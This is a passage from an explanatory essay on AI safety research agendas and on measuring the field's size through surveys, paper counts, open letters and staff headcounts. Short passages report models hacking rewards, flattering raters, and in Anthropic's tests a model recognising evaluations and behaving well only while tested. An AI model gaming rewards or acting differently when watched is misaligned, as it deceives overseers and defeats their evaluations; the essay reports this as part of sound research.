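One can notice this failure by comparing the list of problems before and after someone adopts a definition. If a problem has disappeared from the list without being solved, somebody should be able to say who is now responsible for it. Shah and colleagues partly pass this test because they openly say that they leave structural risks aside and explain why.

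### Problems chosen because they yield papers

Researchers who have to publish within a year are attracted to problems that have benchmarks. Fewer people take up a question such as whether AI systems reason well about philosophy, because it has no score to improve.

Dai makes a broader argument in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, and illegible if they can't. He argues that they are unlikely to deploy a system while they know a legible problem is unsolved. Solving legible problems therefore leads to earlier deployment, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Researchers and funders are also more likely to overlook illegible problems. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have low or even negative value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost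 as good as solving it. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he lists problems he considers illegible, including the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy if they are to help with safety research.

Several commenters doubted that leaders wait for legible problems to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot, Grok. The recent safety delays at OpenAI and Anthropic give Dai's assumption some support, though both companies still release models. Dai also gives a counterargument he thinks is Christiano's, that people may have to solve legible problems first to learn enough to solve the obscure ones.

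Researchers also have a good reason to choose problems with a score, because without one they can easily persuade themselves that they are making progress. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models that stand in for the real goal. A commenter replied that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for using them, and that Newton could not have predicted the uses of mechanics. The team grants that some people in the field should do undirected research, but thinks too many already prefer it.

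A team that has tied its score to a purpose should be able to say what score would be good enough. If it can report only how much the score has improved, the team may be using it mainly to produce papers.

### RLHF

RLHF uses a reward model to stand in for human raters, so developers can train on far more outputs than people could judge. It also lets them train for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness. The method is now a standard part of training chatbots.

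Reinforcement learning from human feedback still has its main limits. Raters reward flattery, and models learn to produce outputs that the reward model scores too highly. When a task is too hard for people to check, their approval is poor evidence that the answer is right.

Amodei and colleagues foresaw much of this in 2016. They listed reward hacking as a separate problem, so anyone who followed their agenda had no reason to think a learned reward would be safe from it. They treated oversight mainly as a matter of cost, so they were less clear about tasks that people cannot judge however much money is spent, such as reviewing a million lines of code that no human could read in time.

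The hardest part was therefore left for last, and the partial solution was valuable enough to sell in the meantime. One commenter on *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* considers RLHF the main example of progress on a legible problem making illegible ones worse. This is plausible, since training on approval removes the faults that raters notice and may leave or even encourage those they miss. But Christiano's counterargument has some merit. Training by debate also takes its reward from a human verdict, so researchers working on harder forms of oversight can build on what they learned from RLHF. Still, the success of RLHF doesn't mean that oversight is solved.

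### Agent foundations

MIRI's researchers did the opposite and started with what they took to be the hardest part.

MIRI researchers made progress on some of the pieces. In 2016, for example, they published logical induction, a procedure for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. It takes far too much computation to be practical, but the agenda's goal was only to find solutions in principle. The central difficulties remain. Nobody has a general method for finding "diamond" in a machine's own model of the world, and ELK, a related problem about trained models, is also unsolved. Nor has anyone found a goal that would make a very capable agent reliably accept correction.

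The direction lost its main institution when MIRI turned to policy and outreach. The problems were still open, but developers had built powerful systems by training large neural networks, and much of the field had moved on to studying those.

Soares and Fallenstein partly foresaw this when they conceded that applications often come before theory. Their warning about trial and error may still be right, but it supports having the theory in time, and they did not explain in the agenda what the separate results would be worth if the theory came late.

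A small group working for about a decade is a weak test of a whole branch of theory, so the outcome does not show that starting with the hardest part is wrong. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher regrets that younger colleagues may give up on a fundamental understanding of intelligence before they know what they are giving up. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller improvements. Both could be true. A funder who backs theory should probably ask for intermediate results that people outside the programme can use, since these would still be useful if the institution closed.

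### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, give the clearest evidence of how a measure can mislead a field. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so it is hard to interpret by itself. A sparse autoencoder represents the model's internal signals as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept.

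In simplified form, training minimises

$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda n$

where $x$ is the original signal, $\hat{x}$ is the signal rebuilt from the features, $n$ is a measure of how many features are active, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using more of them. Neither term measures whether a feature means anything to a person, or whether anyone can use it.

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Researchers solved the problem of scale, training sparse autoencoders on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They also found designs that reconstructed the models' activations more accurately. But the DeepMind team later admitted that it had been unclear how to interpret this improvement, or how low the error needed to be.

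In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tried the practical task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They expected a classifier built from a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on nearly 3,900 others. The test included new tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capitals.

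The comparison was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal signals, which was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used one feature from the autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

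Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the model had no single concept of harmful intent or the autoencoder had failed to find it. Other groups had also reported poor results with sparse autoencoders, including in removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. The team decided to make this research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it.

Later work has mostly supported the decision. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data for which they knew the true features. Three of the four leading designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they accounted for around 71 per cent of the variation in the signal. On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed part of the structure at random:

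| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour through the features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A team could therefore have scored well on all three tests without finding the model's real concepts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that training on 5 million tokens (pieces of text) gives much of the performance of training on 500 million, as measured by reconstruction and several other metrics. But this performance does not guarantee that a second training run would find the same features.

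Sparse autoencoders are still useful when researchers do not know what they are looking for. They have helped researchers discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a given person or thing, and helped uncover a hidden goal that other researchers had planted in a model. Smith and colleagues also used them to spot formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, which a classifier could have exploited. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) achieved similar results with simpler methods when looking for faults in data.

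There is some evidence that the pressure to publish caused the over-investment. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted that there were "surprisingly few negative results", and Smith and colleagues released their negative results as informal notes because they did not think the material suited a paper. But the work by Kantamneni and colleagues and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* both appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, so negative results were publishable. The bigger problem seems to have been that few people made the comparison. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, most studies had relied on measures such as reconstruction error.

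The DeepMind team's two goals did not include a result that would have counted as failure. The team now thinks it would have progressed much faster if it had used proxy tasks from the start. A researcher outside the team, who helped write the 2021 list *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, says in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that he left interpretability off the list because he doubted the approach. He calls the outcome "entirely foreseeable". But he doubted more than sparse autoencoders, and other interpretability methods have since proved useful.

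One such method showed that a safety test was misleading. Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When researchers weakened the internal signal associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Using sparse autoencoders to find the signal worked no better than using a simpler method.

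### Auditing an agenda

A planner or funder can check for all four failures with a written agenda and a few days of an outsider's time:

1. **Combine the parts on paper.** Assume that every subproblem is solved, and write out how the solutions answer the original question. List what each solution assumes about the others, and look for any that would make another's assumptions false.
2. **Price the hardest part.** Name the subproblem that nobody knows how to start on, and write down what the other results would be worth if it stayed unsolved. If the answer is "very little", someone should be working on it now.
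3. **Look for missing problems.** Compare the agenda with one that uses a different rule, such as stages instead of sources of risk. For every problem that appears only in the other agenda, record who is responsible for it, or that nobody is.
4. **Give each score a purpose.** State what score would be good enough, which simple method the new one has to beat, and what result would end the work. Set a date for the decision. The DeepMind team aims to know within two weeks whether a new direction shows promise, and advises extending an exploratory project only once if it has not found a proxy task. Theory needs longer, but it still needs a date.
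5. **Try to break the score.** Ask someone outside the project to find a case where the score improves and safety does not. For example, a lie detector could pass its benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now". *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that the DeepMind team never explains how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. Repeating this step for every new model would help, since a test that worked on one model may fail on the next.

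## Measuring the technical community's attention

A research agenda can pass every item of such an audit and still make no progress if nobody works on it. Saying that AI researchers are "aware" of a problem can mean that they have heard of it, think it important, or work on it. A specialist in medical imaging may know that models can learn to exploit flaws in their reward functions, and may think that someone should study this, but spend her whole career working on tumour imaging.

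Surveys can show whether researchers have heard of a problem and how important they think it is. Publications give some idea of what they work on. Open letters show only which statements people are willing to sign, although newspapers often treat them as evidence of what researchers have heard of, consider important and work on.

### Who has heard of the problems

The most direct method is to ask researchers which terms they know from a list. Severin Field did this with 111 AI experts in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Yet 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many held this view without knowing the name of one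 of the main arguments for it.

Recognising a term is an imperfect test of knowledge. Someone may understand that a robot cannot fetch coffee after a person has switched it off without knowing the term for this idea. Others may claim to know a term because it sounds familiar, and a survey can estimate how many do so by including an invented term. With a sample of 111 people, the 21 per cent also has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

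AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asks them how much thought they have given to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". The answers range from "very little", for people who cannot remember thinking about the subject, to "a great deal", for people with a particular interest in it. In 2023, 10.3 per cent chose "a great deal", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The question measures interest better than knowledge, since a person can think about a subject for years without reading any research on it.

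### Who thinks safety research important

AI Impacts invites people who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal to its surveys, whatever their subject. It drew on two conferences in 2022 and six venues in 2023, when it wrote to about 20,000 authors and 2,778 replied, or 15 per cent. It carried out the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, or 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of those replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

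One survey question is whether society should prioritise AI safety research more or less than it does now. In 2016, 49 per cent answered "more" or "much more", and in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 69 per cent did. The share was about 70 per cent in 2023, according to a post by AI Impacts that DailyAI reproduced, and 72 per cent in December 2024. Most of the rise therefore came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The later figures come from a wider group of authors, so a difference of two or three points between editions is little evidence of a change in opinion.

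The question lets respondents ask for more safety research without saying how much more, or which other research should lose funding to pay for it. Their answers also depend on how much safety research they think there is already, and many researchers in other fields have little reason to know how much there is.

Wanting more "safety" research does not necessarily mean wanting more work on alignment. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent of respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI system with the wrong goals. Some of the 72 per cent who want more safety research may mainly want better ways to detect deepfakes. Respondents were also evenly split on the speed of AI development, with 34 per cent saying they would feel most optimistic if it went faster over the next five years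 and 34 per cent if it went slower.

#### The people who did not answer

Nine out of ten of the people invited in 2024 did not reply. This would bias the result if people who favour safety research were more likely to answer. Suppose they are $r$ times as likely to answer as everyone else. If a share $s$ of the respondents favours more safety research, the share among everyone invited is

$p = \dfrac{s}{s + r(1 - s)}$

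With $s$ = 0.72 and $r$ = 2, $p$ is about 0.56, which is still a majority. The majority would disappear only if supporters were at least about 2.6 times as likely as non-supporters to answer.

To prevent a bias of this size, AI Impacts described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" in its 2023 invitation and offered respondents about $50. It also looked up the characteristics of many people who had not replied. Women responded at about 66 per cent of the average rate, and people who took their first degree in Asia at 84 per cent. These gaps are much smaller than a factor of 2.6, although people's opinions could affect whether they reply more than their sex or education does.

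The survey's most quoted question is about the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as the whole group, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce that median. This further check is reassuring, but it comes from the survey's own organisers and dates from an edition with a higher response rate. Researchers at the leading AI companies also publish less than they used to, so a list of authors probably contains too few of them, a problem that reminders or payments cannot fix.

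#### How much the wording matters

The median answer to the general version of the extinction question rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in December 2024. Concern may not have doubled, because people mostly answer such questions in round numbers, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in 2024, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. If two in every hundred respondents had answered 5 per cent instead, the median would have dropped below 10. The mean, 18.3 per cent on the general version, is higher than the median because about a quarter of respondents gave 25 per cent or more.

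A median doesn't show how much respondents disagree. In 2022, AI Impacts asked about the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad. Of the respondents, 48 per cent put it at 10 per cent or higher and 25 per cent put it at zero.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the general version of the question to AI models, word for word, and their answer of 10% matches the researchers' median. It is easy to give a percentage that looks reasonable, so the survey of researchers is better evidence that they do not dismiss the risk than of how large it is.

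On other questions, wording can change the answers substantially. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. AI Impacts does not know why the answers to two such similar questions are 56 years apart. Answers to the three versions of the extinction question in 2023 were much closer, with medians of 5 or 10 per cent.

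Some critics suspect that the choice of questions reflects the interests of the survey's funders. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that has supported campaigns about existential risk. AI Impacts replies that it finds money for such work easily, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias.

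The best answer to this suspicion is a separate survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, who questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2025. In reply to an open question, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent when asked and still worry more from day to day about fraud or unemployment. The open question is probably the better guide to what researchers think about without prompting. But the survey's response rate was only 4 per cent, and AI Impacts complains that it was not transparent about how it chose whom to invite.

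#### Asking specialists, or asking quickly

Surveys of specialists in AI risk find much more pessimism. In MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), 272 such specialists from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of risk. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent for 18 of the risks if nobody took further measures, and for five if reasonable and cost-effective measures were taken.

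These figures are hard to compare with those of AI Impacts. A catastrophe here could be a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction. The specialists may well understand the risks better than the average conference author, but they chose to work on AI risk, so their answers cannot show how far concern has spread beyond people who were already worried.

Small surveys are quick to run, which matters when the existing data are almost two years old. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, carried out from 1 to 9 October 2026. Almost four in ten wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The difference between this and the 34 per cent who preferred a slower pace in December 2024 is weak evidence that opinion has changed, or that the attack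 on Hugging Face changed it, because the two surveys asked different questions and even a perfectly random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about nine points.

### What researchers publish

Writing a paper takes months, so papers are better evidence than opinions of what researchers actually do. Most AI researchers post their work on arXiv, a server for papers that have not necessarily been through peer review. A search there for phrases specific to AI safety, counting each paper once, finds 351 papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025. The number grew almost elevenfold in four years. The average annual growth was

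$\left(\dfrac{3{,}813}{351}\right)^{1/4} - 1 \approx 0.82$

or 82 per cent. The table compares this count with separate searches for two topics.

| Year | Distinct safety papers | Growth on the year before | Search for RLHF and related methods | Search for interpretability methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | – | 25 | 69 |
| 2022 | 427 | 22% | 43 | 81 |
| 2023 | 890 | 108% | 275 | 125 |
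| 2024 | 2,191 | 146% | 1,010 | 257 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 74% | 1,777 | 657 |

Adding up the results of a separate search for each topic counts some papers more than once. For example, a paper that uses sparse autoencoders to find faults in a reward model would turn up under both RLHF and interpretability. If one search finds 100 papers, another finds 80, and 30 papers appear in both, the sum is 180 but there are only 150 papers. The error grows with the number of topics, particularly when one topic is part of another. Joining all the phrases with "or" in a single search avoids the problem, because each paper is returned once.

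Counting each paper once does not help if the search finds the wrong papers. The word "interpretability" appears in much ordinary machine-learning research, such as work on models that explain medical diagnoses. Dropping it as a standalone term from the interpretability search cut the number of results severalfold. A search for "truthfulness" mainly finds papers on chatbots that get facts wrong.

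Keyword searches also miss work published before its current name became common. Agent foundations barely appears in such a search before 2024, although MIRI published its agenda ten years earlier. The search phrases come from today's vocabulary, so they are more likely to match recent papers than old ones. Some of the elevenfold growth therefore reflects wider use of those phrases rather than more research.

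The figures for RLHF have a different problem: as a measure of attention to alignment, they are much too high. The number of papers rose about seventyfold because the method became a standard way to train chatbots. Many of the researchers were presumably trying to make a better product and would not describe their work as safety research.

#### Safety papers as a share of all AI papers

AI research as a whole has also grown quickly, so the number of safety papers can rise a lot without safety's share of the field growing much. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks scientific publishing, estimated that about 2 per cent of AI papers between 2017 and 2022 were on safety.

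A second estimate uses data from Roytburg and Miller (2025), *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They left out arXiv, partly because researchers often post papers there while a conference is considering them, so the same paper could be counted twice. They searched for 114 keywords from safety research and 102 from AI ethics, which covers issues such as fairness and accountability in systems already in use. They then used a language model to check whether each matching paper really belonged.

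This left 6,442 papers. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, which is 2.8 per cent of all the papers collected. Including the 609 papers that matched both kinds of keyword raises the share to 3.4 per cent, and adding the ethics papers raises it to 6.3 per cent, more than double the share under the narrowest definition of safety. Three of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics, safety or security, so the share at an ordinary AI conference is probably lower. That would bring it close to the Georgetown figure.

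About seven in ten published AI researchers want society to give safety research a higher priority, but only two or three AI papers in a hundred are about it. These figures are compatible, because a researcher may think that safety should make up 5 per cent of papers and that someone else should write them. She may also lack the training, or have a grant for something else. Persuading more researchers that safety matters might do little by itself, because most already say it does. It would probably help more to pay for the work, or to describe research problems that people outside the field can start on.

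#### One paper or a career

Authorship is a weak sign of sustained attention. The papers that Roytburg and Miller selected had 20,690 authors, but only 4,564 of them, or 22 per cent, had written more than one of the papers. Some of the others were students at the start of their careers, and some had helped with a single experiment. Anyone using author lists to estimate how many people work in the field would have to decide how to count these one-paper authors.

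Roytburg and Miller studied who works with whom among the 4,564 repeat authors. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Randomly shuffling the labels did not produce a separation this strong. Five per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7 per cent.

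The division may be less sharp than this sounds. More than half of the repeat authors had used keywords from both fields, so they do not fit into either camp. The figures for safety researchers (73.5 per cent) and ethics researchers (68.2 per cent) combine to exactly 83.1 per cent if every collaborator belongs to one camp or the other. This suggests that the calculation either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side.

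The separation between AI ethics and AI safety research affects any measure of attention. Ethics research on "transparency" and safety research on "interpretability" both concern models whose workings people cannot see. If the two groups seldom write together and use different terms, a search using one group's terms will miss relevant work by the other. A funder might then pay for research that has already been done.

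Publication counts also omit research that AI companies don't publish. They may soon become less useful because AI agents can now write papers, as they did in Anthropic's August 2026 study. Once a paper takes only a few dollars and an hour of computer time to produce, a rise in the number of papers no longer shows that human attention has increased.

### Letters and interviews

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial. Prominent AI researchers signed it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

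A signature shows that a person was willing to be publicly associated with a particular text at the time. Signatures from a few well-known researchers are enough to refute the claim that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction.

The number of signatures on a letter doesn't show how common the worry is, because nobody knows how many people saw the letter and decided against signing. Suppose 1,000 of the roughly 20,000 authors on AI Impacts' list signed a letter. The other 95 per cent might disagree with it, object to one phrase, or never have heard of it. A survey with a 10 per cent response rate has the same problem, but its organisers know whom they asked and can compare those who answered with those who did not.

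A letter also doesn't show how its signatories' views differ. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent could both have signed the 2023 statement. The shorter and more general the text, the more people can agree to it, and the less their signatures reveal about their views. The 2015 letter was a call for more research, which an enthusiast for rapid progress could support as easily as a pessimist.

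Signing also doesn't commit anyone to do anything. The company heads who signed in 2023 went on to train more capable models. Their signatures may have been sincere, but companies also benefit from looking responsible. A signature is stronger evidence of sincerity when signing could harm the signatory, as when employees criticise their employer.

Interviews let people explain themselves at greater length, but they raise similar selection problems. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about a half, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10 per cent. Nanda also said he would leave if he did not believe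 his work reduced the danger. His colleague Mary Phuong advised viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

Palisade admits that the people it interviewed are not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. It had released only 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. The interviews show why some well-informed people are worried, but not how many of their colleagues are. To find that out, Palisade would have to ask everyone on a fixed list of employees the same few questions and publish the number who declined.

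## Counting researchers and research groups

One way to estimate how many people do safety research for a living is to list the organisations that employ them and estimate how many staff at each work on safety. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, did this in September 2025 and estimated about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 had been 300 and 100.

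### From a list to a growth rate

McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. For each one, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at the number of FTEs. He also recorded when each organisation opened and, in three cases, when it closed.

To get a total for an earlier year, he added up the staff of every organisation open in that year. He then fitted a curve to the yearly totals since 2010. For technical work, exponential growth fitted best, at 21 per cent a year in FTEs and 24 per cent in organisations. At 21 per cent, the number of FTEs doubles about every three and a half years:

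$\dfrac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.21} \approx 3.6$

He reports growth of about 30 per cent a year for non-technical work, but he fitted a straight line, which assumes that the same number of people is added every year. The percentage therefore falls as the total rises, so 30 per cent is a poor guide to future growth.

McAleese first counted 645 technical FTEs, of whom 620 worked at organisations that were still active. A reader then noticed that Apart Research appeared twice. The corrected text gives 629 and 604, although the bottom row of the table still shows 645. His 2022 model predicted 484 for 2025, about 20 per cent below the corrected count of 604.

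McAleese's estimates for past years are the weakest part of his count, because he assumed that every organisation had always had its present staff. He counts Google DeepMind, for example, as 30 FTEs in every year since 2010, though he accepts that this is probably too high for the early years. The groups on his list that existed in 2015 add up to 56 FTEs, but a reader who was around at the time would have guessed that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI.

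If the early totals are too high, growth looks slower than it was. From 56 FTEs in 2015 to 604 in 2025, average growth is

$\left(\dfrac{604}{56}\right)^{1/10} - 1 \approx 0.27$

or 27 per cent a year. Starting from 30, it would be 35 per cent. Another reader compared the fitted 21 per cent with growth of perhaps 30 to 40 per cent a year among people who make AI more capable, and suggested that safety was falling behind. It may be, but the assumption about constant staff could account for most of that difference.

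Growth since 2022 is also uncertain. A rise from 300 to 600 FTEs in three years is 26 per cent a year. The 2025 list includes groups that McAleese missed in 2022, though, so 300 is probably too low. The groups on the list that were open in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs, which would make growth only 16 per cent a year. But 386 is probably too high, because it includes staff that young organisations hired later. The true rate for the groups on the list is therefore likely to be between 16 and 26 per cent.

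### People outside the listed groups

The count covers people who work at organisations known for AI safety. A university researcher who spends half her time testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and half on new alignment methods ought to count as half an FTE, but she is probably not counted at all unless her group describes its work as safety research. McAleese agrees that he used the number of staff at safety organisations as a stand-in for the size of the field.

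A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley thought this produced a significant undercount, especially of academics. The list gives the centre 10 FTEs, but the researcher estimated 18. The researcher also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "safety" in their names. Only one group on the technical list is clearly Chinese, a team at Peking University with 10 FTEs.

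The lists also overcount. The non-technical list includes 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of the centre guessed that only about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. The technical total includes 20 FTEs at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and 10 at a London centre and its related programmes. These people help others to do research, so a funder counting the people who work on research problems should leave most of them out.

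One reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. His earlier count had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while his later one has more than 100 for the same year. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been working for years, he is probably also missing people today, equal to 50 to 100 per cent of his current count. That would bring the total to between about 900 and 1,200. But new discoveries explain only part of the revision. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. He later assumed constant staff instead, which raised the early totals even for organisations he already knew about. The revisions are therefore weak evidence for an undercount of that size, although the missing academics and Chinese groups may still amount to hundreds of people.

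### Safety staff at AI companies

The numbers for companies are among the most doubtful. McAleese gives Anthropic 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. He counted teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, partly by looking at what they had published. One reader believed Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. McAleese acknowledges that his count would miss staff who work on safety only some of the time, and a company may have many of them.

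In March 2026, AI companies declined to give Olson (2026) figures for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a column comparing their safety staffing. She turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The column, which also appeared in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees between them, so safety staff made up at most 3.4 per cent.

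Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, about three times McAleese's figure. Hiring in the six months between the two counts may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from Glass.ai's broader definition of safety staff. Glass.ai included people who keep systems secure or stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, as well as fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults.

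OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson the estimates were too low. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the figure "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. This is plausible, because an engineer who trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests might not have "safety" in their job title. But a company that wants credit for such people could publish its own count and explain whom it includes.

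Arb Research's upper bounds, also based on public information, are 5 per cent for Anthropic, 3 per cent for both Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2 per cent for Meta and 1 per cent for xAI. These bounds roughly agree with the Glass.ai total, but that is only mildly reassuring, because people whose work is not public would be missing from both.

Safety researchers can also become a smaller share of all employees while their number grows. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers among 2,000 employees, or 5 per cent. If it hires 1,000 salespeople and 25 safety researchers, the share drops to 4.1 per cent although the safety team has grown by a quarter. Something like this may be happening at Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found that within a year sales and related roles rose from 17 to 31 per cent of job openings at Anthropic and from 18 to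 28 per cent at OpenAI. Job openings are not the same as hires, but dividing safety researchers by all researchers would still give a better comparison between companies.

Published research is a poor proxy for staff numbers. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. However, one reader pointed out that the analysis seemed to have missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. Another noted that companies rarely publish the work that improves their best models, so safety makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research.

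Adding Arb Research's estimate of more than 500 FTEs working on incremental methods changes the total most. The technical total rises from 604 to at least 1,104 if none of them are on McAleese's list, or to at least 1,014 if all 90 of his company FTEs are among them.

| Who counts | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|
| Staff of active groups on McAleese's list | 604 |
| The same list, with the Glass.ai figure for company staff | About 890 |
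| The same list, plus the people Arb Research puts at more than 500 | More than 1,000 |

Readers who think incremental methods will carry over to much more capable systems have good reason to use the last figure, but those who think the methods will fail on a superintelligence will regard most of the extra 500 as people improving a product. The second and third rows overlap, so adding their extra staff together would count some people twice.

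### How dedicated groups arose

The corrected list shows when today's technical groups opened. It lists Google DeepMind and OpenAI under the year each company started work, even if its safety team came later. The full-time-equivalent (FTE) staff figures are the most recent estimates and include 25 FTEs at three groups that had closed.

| Opened | Groups | FTEs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2015 | 5 | 56 | MIRI, Google DeepMind |
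| 2016–2019 | 8 | 78 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI |
| 2020–2021 | 12 | 130 | Anthropic, Redwood Research, ARC |
| 2022 | 14 | 122 | Center for AI Safety, Apart Research |
| 2023 | 10 | 136 | UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research |
| 2024 | 15 | 83 | Goodfire, Transluce, Palisade Research |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 24 | LawZero |

The earliest groups were small institutes founded before there was an AI industry to study. MIRI began in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a group of philosophers and scientists at Oxford, began in 2005. Universities became involved on a larger scale around 2016, when the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened and several professors started safety groups. A professor can build such a group around a few doctoral students, so many of these entries are groups of ten people or fewer.

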